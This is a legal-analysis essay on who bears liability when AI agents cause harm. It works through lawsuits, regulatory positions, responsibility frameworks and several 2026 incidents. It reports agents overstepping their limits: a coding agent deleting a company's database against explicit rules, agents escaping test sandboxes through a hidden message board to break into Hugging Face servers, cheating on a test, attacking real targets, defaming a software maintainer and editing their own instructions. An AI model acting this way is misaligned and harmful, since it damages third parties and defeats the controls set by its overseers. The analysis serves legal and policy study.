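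In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and stresses that each customer turns on and configures the features. No court has yet decided whether Workday was anyone's agent or whether its software discriminated.

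Workday and Perplexity both argued, in essence, that the customer acted and the company only supplied software. Perplexity's argument succeeded under a statute that bases liability on who accessed a computer, while Workday's has so far failed under statutes that expressly include agents. The same provider could therefore be treated as a toolmaker in one lawsuit and a legal agent in another, even if its software worked the same way in both.

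### What AB 316 rules out

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has blocked the independent-actor argument by barring defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper with a similar conclusion, that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility.

The injured person must still prove every element of a claim, because the law does not make anyone liable on its own. The defendant keeps its other defences and can present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault.

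These defences will often rest on the same facts as the forbidden one. In version C, the shop's owner may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but may show that the instructions forbade fake reviews, that the provider had promised the agent would follow instructions, and that no sensible shopkeeper would have expected what happened. A jury that hears this evidence will still learn that the agent acted on its own. AB 316 is still useful because it makes each defendant address its own conduct and stops them all from blaming the agent, which nobody can sue.

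### Ferguson's tool argument

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who set aside the Rytr order, takes the instrument view. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools." If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan interprets this as a warning to companies that hope to escape liability by describing their agents as people. Ferguson thinks the FTC should use its existing powers before anyone asks for new laws. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he raised the possibility of pursuing AI developers under the powers the agency uses against businesses that don't disclose data breaches.

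Within a week, news reports confirmed that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The investigation reportedly covers the companies' safety controls on agents, their handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. In one of these, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, in July 2026. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over this and other alleged attacks. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety.

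Ferguson's argument is sound when the agent obeys. In version A, the owner ordered fake reviews and got them, so blaming the software instead of the owner would be absurd. But the argument is less useful when a tool does something nobody told it to do. If a drill starts by itself and injures someone, people ask first about the drill and then about the company that made it.

An incident from April 2026 shows the difficulty. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. After hitting a credential problem, the agent came across an unrelated file containing a token that gave access to PocketOS's cloud account. With that token, it deleted a storage volume. This destroyed the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody had told the agent to delete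 anything, and it broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

Ferguson replies that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, their records later showed that it had done what it was told. That may be true of the cases he had in mind, but it is not true of PocketOS. Brinsa offers a better reason for holding people responsible there. The agent never exceeded the access people had given it, because somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation before deleting the volume. This reason supports Ferguson's conclusion that humans are responsible, but it depends on how carefully they controlled access and has little to do with whether the agent obeyed.

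"Told" can also be read narrowly or broadly. The owner in version B told the agent to raise the shop's rating, and fake reviews do raise ratings. If giving an agent a broad goal counts as telling it to use every method that achieves that goal, almost any agent does what somebody told it to do. Ferguson could then call nearly all agents obedient, but that description would no longer show who picked the harmful method.

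### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Dogs may be a better comparison for AI agents than drills, because the law has long held people responsible for bites they didn't command. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has developed a "canine agentic framework" with the computer scientist Josh Joseph and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Weinstock describes its two factors in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). Dangerousness is how much harm a system can do, which rises sharply if, for example, it has access to money. Domesticity is the system's relationship to a responsible party, including how much control that party has over it.

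Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, traces the idea to medieval English law, which left most dogs alone, regulated dangerous ones through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed. The two factors produce four categories, with examples from both articles:

| Category | Danger | Responsible owner | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot; a New York City chatbot that gave business owners false legal advice |
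| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI; a system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that attacked a software maintainer online; an open model that thousands of people have modified |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent with no clear owner that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock compares AI agents to animals. A Pomeranian's owner pays for its bites, and a pit bull's owner also has to train it, but the victim of a fox or a wolf has nobody to sue. Weinstock wants to ensure that ownerless agents, the foxes and wolves, have owners too. A bank's website could, for instance, refuse any agent that doesn't carry identification of its owner.

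The framework is helpful on disobedience, but some of its examples show that domesticity combines the problem of agents that escape their owners' control with the problem of agents whose owners nobody can identify. A collar would solve only the second problem. The agent that attacked the software maintainer is supposed to be an ownerless fox, but a person was running it and had reportedly given it permission to blog. Farrar describes the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI was known to be running those agents and California knew whom to sue.

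Weinstock expects true wolves to appear when thousands of agents delegate work to one another and nobody can trace a result to the person who started it. He also worries about agents that keep running after their owners forget them, which he compares to stray dogs. For now, most agents that cause harm have too many possible owners. The coffee shop's agent could be said to belong to either the shop or the provider, and the framework does not show which of them controlled it.

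### Making the AI a legal person

If an agent really had no owner, lawmakers could make it a legal person so that victims could sue it. Legal persons need not be human. Companies, for example, can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) notes that the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017. In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. A handful of American states have instead introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood.

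The case for personhood is strongest for the wolves. An agent that earns money could pay compensation from its earnings, and a court could order the agent to do so without first finding a human who controlled it. Weinstock prefers to call this "incorporation", because the word "personhood" makes people nervous, and thinks it is worth planning for now in case lawmakers want it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Milei's proposal on the grounds that an AI agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Lawmakers could address the lack of money by requiring each agent to hold capital or insurance. But somebody would have to supply the capital, and if that supplier can be identified, the law could require them to insure the agent without making the agent a legal person. Legal personhood without a capital or insurance requirement would be worse for victims than the present law, since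 a company could hand its riskiest work to an agent with no money.

Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, compares AI agents with earlier nonhuman legal persons in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but that they have always acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents, she argues, can act without such a person, and giving them legal status would not supply one.

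## Where agency shifts from user to system

Labels such as "tool" and "employee" are too coarse for deciding who is responsible for what an AI agent does, because a user may decide some parts of a harmful act and leave others open. It is more useful to break the act into the choices behind it and ask who made each one.

### Five choices and a test

A harmful act by an agent usually involves five choices:

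- **Goal:** what the act is for, such as a higher rating.
- **Method:** how to achieve the goal, such as fake reviews.
- **Content:** the details of what the agent writes or does, such as the sentence about repacked grinders.
- **Target:** whom or what the act affects, such as the rival.
- **Go-ahead:** the decision to act, such as posting a review instead of saving it as a draft.

In this section, a person makes a choice by specifying it. If the instructions leave something open and the model's output settles it, the agent has made the choice, using the word as loosely as when we say an agent "plans".

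*Roommates.com* suggests asking who made the choice that made an act unlawful. Kozinski asked whether a website had helped to supply the unlawful part of its users' content. Applying his question to acts is a proposal, not settled law. He was interpreting an immunity for published information, not dividing an agent's conduct into choices. The answer also does not establish liability by itself.

Counting the choices would give the wrong answer. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to publish a comparison with a named competitor at once, and the agent invents an accusation of fraud. The shopkeeper made four of the five choices, but the comparison was unlawful only because of what the agent invented. Kozinski's editor likewise became involved in a libel by deleting the word "not".

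Which choice matters depends on what made the act wrong. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, the problem was that he hadn't approved the purchase. If an agent frees up space on a server by deleting a client's only archive, the problem is the choice of what to delete. If a user asks an agent to ruin a competitor with lies, the user has already made the unlawful choice, however much the agent contributes.

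### The coffee-grinder case, solved

The coffee shop's reviews involve two separate wrongs. The first is the method, since fake reviews deceive customers regardless of their content. The second is the one false sentence the rival complains about, which is wrong because of what it claims and whom it targets.

| Choice | A: owner orders fake reviews | B: owner leaves method open | C: owner forbids fake reviews | D: stranger hides an instruction |
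|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (higher rating) | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Method (fake reviews) | Owner | Agent | Agent, against orders | Stranger |
| Content (false sentence) | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Target (the rival) | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Go-ahead (posting) | Owner | Agent | Agent, against orders | Stranger |

In version A, the owner ordered the deception and is responsible for it. The agent picked the target and wrote the sentence, but that is a weak excuse for the owner, because anyone who orders invented testimonials has asked for invented facts. The software still supplied the words that harmed the rival, so the owner and the provider may both be responsible for the same sentence.

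In version B the owner specified only a lawful goal and everything unlawful came from the agent, so the harmful choice was no longer the owner's. The owner made the harm possible by connecting the agent to a browser and letting it post without asking, but that added nothing to what was unlawful about it. The owner may still have been careless.

Version C is better for the owner, who considered and rejected the method, and worse for the provider, whose product did not follow a clear instruction. If a court still held the owner liable, by analogy with *Limpus*, it would be because the agent was working for the owner, not because the owner chose the unlawful method.

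In version D the stranger chose the deception and is the obvious defendant, if anyone can find them. But the stranger never mentioned the rival, so the false sentence again came from the agent. The provider would have to explain what it had done to protect the agent from hidden instructions.

One weakness of the test is that the choices aren't always separate, because a narrow goal can leave only one method. Suppose the shop has 100 reviews averaging 3.6 stars and the owner demands an average of 4.8 by Friday. That would take 600 new reviews, all with five stars. An owner who understands this has effectively ordered fake reviews, even without mentioning them.

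### Knowing, and avoiding knowing

The owner's knowledge can also change the result in version B. Suppose the agent posted fake reviews last month, the owner saw them, and the owner now gives it the same task again. The instruction still leaves the method open, but the owner knows what it is likely to produce. If the agent has posted fake reviews every time, repeating the request amounts to ordering them, as in version A. If it did so once in thirty tasks and the provider then announced a fix, the owner has taken a risk, and the owner's responsibility depends on whether taking it was careless.

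Suppose an owner suspects that an agent cheats, and the owner switches off its activity reports to avoid finding out. American courts call this wilful blindness, and they generally treat it as knowledge when someone believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. An owner who never thought to check hasn't deliberately avoided anything and is careless at most. Suspicion is hard to prove, but switching off the reports the day after a customer complained would be good evidence of it.

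The agent does the same things in these variations as in the original version B, so a record of its work would not be enough to show whether the owner really chose the method.

### The responsibility gap

The word "agent" in the table doesn't identify a defendant. When the user no longer makes a choice, responsibility for it passes to whoever shaped it or could have prevented it. That may be the developer, if its training made the model prone to deception, or the provider, if it sold the agent for marketing without checking what the agent posted. It may also be the deployer, who decided what the agent could access. The shop's owner is both user and deployer, so even an owner who isn't responsible for the request may be responsible for letting the agent post in public unchecked.

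In some cases, nobody may be responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that such cases would become more common as machines learned. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows how candles work, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

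Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that learns which terrain is hard to cross by storing images of the ground it has covered. It drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on data it gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its manufacturer can't remove them all. Nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for what they do, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

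*The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies this argument to AI agents, claiming that an agent may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over it. But complete control is too strict a standard, since no employer has it over a bus driver. Having controlled the decision to put something risky to use is often enough for responsibility. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

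Most agents built on language models also differ from the machines that worried Matthias, because the model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. A developer can therefore give the same model the same task a thousand times and count how often it posts fake reviews. The count won't predict what the model does in a particular run, but it can distinguish a one-in-ten risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

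One reply to Matthias is that the responsibility gap is really a lack of proof. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on auditing systems of many agents, proposes creating records from which investigators can work out what caused a harm. In version D, such records could reveal the stranger's hidden instruction, but the gap would remain if complete records showed that everyone had been careful and the agent had caused harm anyway.

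Another reply is that the gap results from rules that lawmakers can change. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think the gap is irresolvable, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. It counts Matthias among the fatalists, somewhat unfairly, since *The responsibility gap* ends by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation. A legislature could, for example, make providers pay for certain harms whether or not they could have prevented them. This would compensate the coffee-grinder rival but would not make the provider blameworthy, so the reply is more convincing about compensation than about punishment.

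### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to find the missing proof, which they call Operational Agency. It is a legal fiction, meaning something that courts treat as true because it is useful. Corporate personhood is also a legal fiction, but it can shield the people behind a company. Mukherjee and Chang want a "permeable" one. A court would examine an agent as if it had the states of mind that the law looks for, and use the results as evidence about the people who built and used it. Three properties of the agent stand in for the usual elements of fault:

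- **Goal-directedness stands in for intent.** A court would look at what the developer optimised the system to do, using evidence such as reward functions and training data. A system that the developer rewarded for getting around copyright protection would be evidence of intent to infringe. Rewarding it for keeping users engaged "at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence.
- **Predictive processing stands in for foresight.** If the system could predict a harm, or its logs contained warnings of it, the developer cannot easily claim that the harm was unforeseeable.
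- **Safety architecture stands in for care.** A court would compare the system's safeguards with others that the developer could feasibly have built.

Mukherjee and Chang assess the safeguards using a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. Suppose checking reviews before posting them would cost the coffee shop's provider $20,000 a year, and without the check there is a 10% chance each year of a $500,000 loss to some other business. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so omitting the check is negligent.

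The framework then places the agent in a causal graph whose nodes are people, companies and AI agents. An arrow from one node to another represents an influence, such as a prompt or a design decision. The court uses the three properties to judge how much each influence contributed to the harm, and gives its arrow a light, moderate or heavy weight. It then follows the arrows back through the agents to people and companies.

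Mukherjee and Chang demonstrate this with CreatorBot, the agent that launches ScraperBots to harvest copyrighted material:

1. **From the developer to CreatorBot.** Suppose that internal documents show that the developer rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly and gave legal compliance a lower priority. The developer's own tests repeatedly found that infringing scraping was the most efficient method. CreatorBot's logs contain warnings of probable infringement, after which it proceeded anyway. Its only safeguard was a simple blocklist of known pirate sites, although a better filter was feasible. This arrow is heavy.
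2. **From the user to CreatorBot.** A naive user asks for a report on market trends in renewable energy and doesn't know about the scraping. This arrow is light. A sophisticated user tells CreatorBot to take everything from a competitor's private research portal and bypass any access restrictions. That arrow is heavy.
3. **From CreatorBot to the ScraperBots.** Launching the ScraperBots was a predictable result of how the developer had built CreatorBot. It therefore doesn't break the chain between the developer and the infringement.

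The graph points to the developer when the user is naive, and to both the developer and the user when the user is sophisticated. In the second case, the user's prompt might count as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the developer of responsibility, but the developer might still be partly liable for making a tool that was so easy to exploit. The five choices give similar results because the naive user picked only the goal, while the sophisticated user also picked the method and the target. Operational Agency adds a way to trace a choice the agent made to the company behind it.

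The example is persuasive partly because the evidence is damning. A more typical developer would have mixed test results and a safeguard that usually works. Two judges could then reasonably give the same arrow different weights. Mukherjee and Chang accept that setting the weights would be a central task for the court, with help from expert witnesses.

Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer who trains a model on documents that describe a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. But developers train large models on texts about nearly every kind of wrongdoing, so this would make almost any harm foreseeable. Specific warnings in the system's logs are much better evidence, but relying on them gives developers a reason to build systems that produce fewer warnings, much as Prodigy had a reason to stop moderating. Mukherjee and Chang partly address this by treating a failure to test rigorously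 as strong evidence of carelessness.

### The case for leaving responsibility with the user

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. Burgess uses Promise Theory, which models a system as independent parties that can make promises only about their own behaviour, to derive the Downstream Principle, that whoever receives something is responsible for choosing to accept it. Under this principle, the model's provider is responsible for accepting a prompt, and the agent for acting on the model's reply. Burgess gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" for the agent and the end user "final responsibility" for using the whole chain, and adds that users usually accept the risks in the terms and conditions.

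On this view, the naive user of CreatorBot would have final responsibility for using a system whose scraping they could not see, and the coffee shop's owner would have final responsibility even in version C. The principle has some practical appeal because users can refuse to use an agent, and making them bear the consequences would encourage them to choose carefully.

But accepting a service means little if the user can't find out what it will do. The principle also works poorly for third parties. The rival is furthest downstream and never had a chance to refuse the false review. The terms and conditions don't help either, since they are an agreement between only the user and the provider.

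Burgess accepts that negligent policies could change how blame is divided. Under this exception, most of the evidence that Mukherjee and Chang would examine becomes relevant again. Burgess also imagines people treating AI agents first as artifacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals, which would raise the same problems as legal personhood.

### Levels of autonomy

How many choices a user could have made depends on how the agent works. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays:

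| Level | User's role | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The plan and the actions; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | A share of the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Preferences and corrections; the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Only what the agent can't resolve alone, such as passwords and consequential actions |
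| 5 | Observer | Only whether to switch the agent off |

A request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States illustrates the levels of autonomy. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and keeps the data analysis for themselves. At level 4, the agent shows its plan without asking for comments and interrupts only for things like a password or confirmation of the report's format. At level 5, it simply delivers a finished report. Because the model and its tools are the same at every level, autonomy is a design decision separate from the agent's capabilities.

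The user loses some of the five choices at each step up the scale. Method and content are the first choices lost, and at level 5 the user no longer gives the go-ahead either. A company that builds a level 5 agent has decided that its users won't make these choices, so it is in a poor position to blame them for choosing badly.

The levels are less useful as a measure of danger. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to one that needs a single easy approval first. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment change. A court could use such a certificate as evidence of which choices the developer had left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks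 of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agent that attacked a software maintainer in February 2026 is a good test case because both the victim and the person who ran the agent have described what happened. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The agent, called MJ Rathbun and running on OpenClaw, submitted a small performance improvement for a task labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Matplotlib reserves such tasks for people who are learning to contribute, and it requires that a human understand any new code. Shambaugh rejected the submission.

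The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it in the discussion. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but much of it speculates about his motives. American courts often treat such speculation as opinion, so a lawsuit would probably depend on the invented details.

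The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment", as reported in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.)

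The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to support free speech, not to "stand down", and not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

If the operator's account is true, the case resembles version B. The operator chose a lawful goal, and the agent chose the method (a public attack), the target (Shambaugh), and the content. The main difference is that the coffee shop's owner never discussed approval with the agent, while this operator's agent reported back and the operator told it to stop asking. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the operator gave up the role of approver and became close to an observer. So the deployer, and not just the developer, helped set the agent's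 level of autonomy.

This is good evidence that the operator was careless, though it doesn't make the operator the author of the attack. The operator gave the agent a blog, accounts and a combative personality, but chose not to check what it wrote. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the post appeared. By then the operator was in the same position as a shop owner who has seen the fake reviews, and would have found it much harder to disown a second attack. The agent apologised, and Shambaugh found no further attacks.

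All of this depends on an anonymous statement that nobody can verify, and Axios said only that the agent "allegedly" produced the post in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post or prompted it in an ordinary chat. The best evidence for autonomy is the timing. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked around the clock for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. However, the public has no record of the messages between the operator and the agent.

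Even within the 75%, responsibility depends on who wrote the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit its own personality file, and the operator claims not to know when that line appeared. If the operator wrote it, they encouraged confrontation, though not lies. If the agent added it, the case is closer to Matthias's Mars vehicle, because the agent changed its own instructions while running. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.

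Shambaugh argues that whether a person ordered the attack or the agent acted on its own matters less than people think, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is a fair point about the danger to the public, but a court would treat someone who ordered a libel very differently from someone who failed to supervise a program.

Operational Agency would help only partly. The personality file is the kind of evidence that Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine, and it suggests carelessness more than intent. The contribution of the companies that made the models is harder to weigh, because the operator switched between models from different providers and no single company could see everything the agent was doing. No company ran the agent as a service either, so only the operator was well placed to stop it.

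The agent later posted a comment disputing that its operator was responsible. It argued that a boss who corrects an employee only after the event bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand. This is backwards, since an employer who warned the employee in advance usually has the better defence.

Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys such an agent is responsible for it in theory, but in practice finding the computer it runs on is impossible. He later found a few clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them. Matthias described a different gap. Here, somebody gave the agent its accounts and told it to act without asking, and a court could hold that person responsible for poor supervision, but the operator came forward anonymously.

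## Intent and foreseeability when nobody asked for the harm

Scott Shambaugh could not find out who ran the agent that attacked him. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said within days that it had run them, and it later published a long account of the incident. But nobody at OpenAI had asked for a break-in, so the company's responsibility depends on what it intended, what its staff knew, and what they should have expected.

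### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked on a virtual computer with no direct internet access but could fetch software from a shared internal server.

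OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Training had also made the research model highly persistent. Agents that got stuck found ways to leave messages for one another on the shared server and to reach the internet through it. They then looked for answers on Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined the message board and 700 helped compromise Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained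 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Some had read online that the test also checked how an agent found the flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents found the flag.

Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. By then the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" (quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging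 Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face has chosen not to sue.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Gained unintended internet access during training | An internal team noticed the access and the message board |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the shared server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
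| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the compromise, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody detected the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | Took control of an internal research cluster | An alert led staff to the agents; they connected them to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI told the public the next day |

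OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to the failure in early July were unaware of the message board, although the on-call staff had identified it in June. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

This account of who knew what comes largely from OpenAI. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June, which matter most for deciding whether the company was careless, fall outside those dates.

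### Other tests that reached real targets

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a different failure from OpenAI's. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

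People therefore gave the instruction to attack, believing that the targets were simulated. They were like a film director who hands an actor a loaded gun, believing it is a prop. The director did not intend to hurt anyone, and the important question is how carefully somebody checked the gun. The models' behaviour was also at fault. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

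A fifth incident casts doubt on whether better information would have stopped them. In a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute found that no harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). In some runs, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. After this result, a company that relies on telling its agents which targets are real would have trouble calling that a reasonable precaution.

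Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they stated more often that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore be smaller outside a test.

### Hacking law and the missing intention

To prove a break-in under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a prosecutor has to identify a person who "intentionally" got into a computer without permission. Some of the statute's other offences cover damage caused recklessly, or even without fault, but they also require intentional access. A company's recklessness about whether its agents would escape does not by itself amount to intentional access.

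A victim who sues under the CFAA has to prove the same violation a prosecutor would. The statute also expressly bars civil claims under it for negligent software design, which is the complaint that would fit these incidents best.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* helps with only part of this. If an agent is a tool and its user is the one who accesses a website, then OpenAI, which was using its own agents, accessed Hugging Face. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI did so "intentionally". If a driver forgets the handbrake and the car rolls into a neighbour's garden, the car is clearly the driver's, but the driver did not decide to enter the garden.

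At the Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for treating the break-ins as crimes. He said the companies' reports would read as a confession with "employee" in place of "AI agent". An employee who used other people's credentials to enter a competitor's servers would probably be guilty of hacking. The employer might be guilty too, because American federal law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

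Ohm's comparison of an AI agent to an employee adds a human who intended the break-in, and the prosecutor has no such person. The comparison is therefore a better argument for changing the law than for prosecuting anyone under it, and Ohm seems to agree. Liu reports that Ohm said criminal statutes that depend on human intent are a difficult fit for autonomous systems, and that he asked for new laws. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, found similar doubts among other legal experts, who pointed to the lack of evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack into other networks.

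Some of the agents' own text looks like evidence of a guilty mind. As they prepared to attack Hugging Face, one wrote "This is arguably unauthorized." Another wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused until a different agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Under Mukherjee and Chang's Operational Agency, a court could use such text as evidence about the company that built the system, because it would show that the model could recognise the problem and that training or monitoring might therefore have caught it. But nobody at OpenAI read those words at the time, and a criminal court is unlikely to convict people based on text their software generated without their knowledge.

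A prosecutor could also try to add up what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. Applied to OpenAI, this approach would combine the knowledge of the team that saw unintended internet access in May with that of the responders who found the compromised server in July. The company would then be treated as knowing that its agents could get out and had done so before. That is strong evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't show that the company knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, much less that it intended them to be there.

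A company would have intent if it knew that its agents were attacking somebody and let them continue, because practical certainty that harm will follow counts as intent. A manager who watched the intrusion and left the test running would have little basis for denying intent. OpenAI's published timeline does not show anyone doing this.

### *LASST v. OpenAI*

California's hacking law is broader than the federal one, and a lawsuit is now testing how much broader. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), accuses OpenAI of "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing someone or something else to access them. The words about causing access help LASST because they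 don't require OpenAI to have carried out the intrusion itself.

LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that it is not seeking damages. Existing law already forbids such entry, but a company that breaks a court order can also be punished for contempt.

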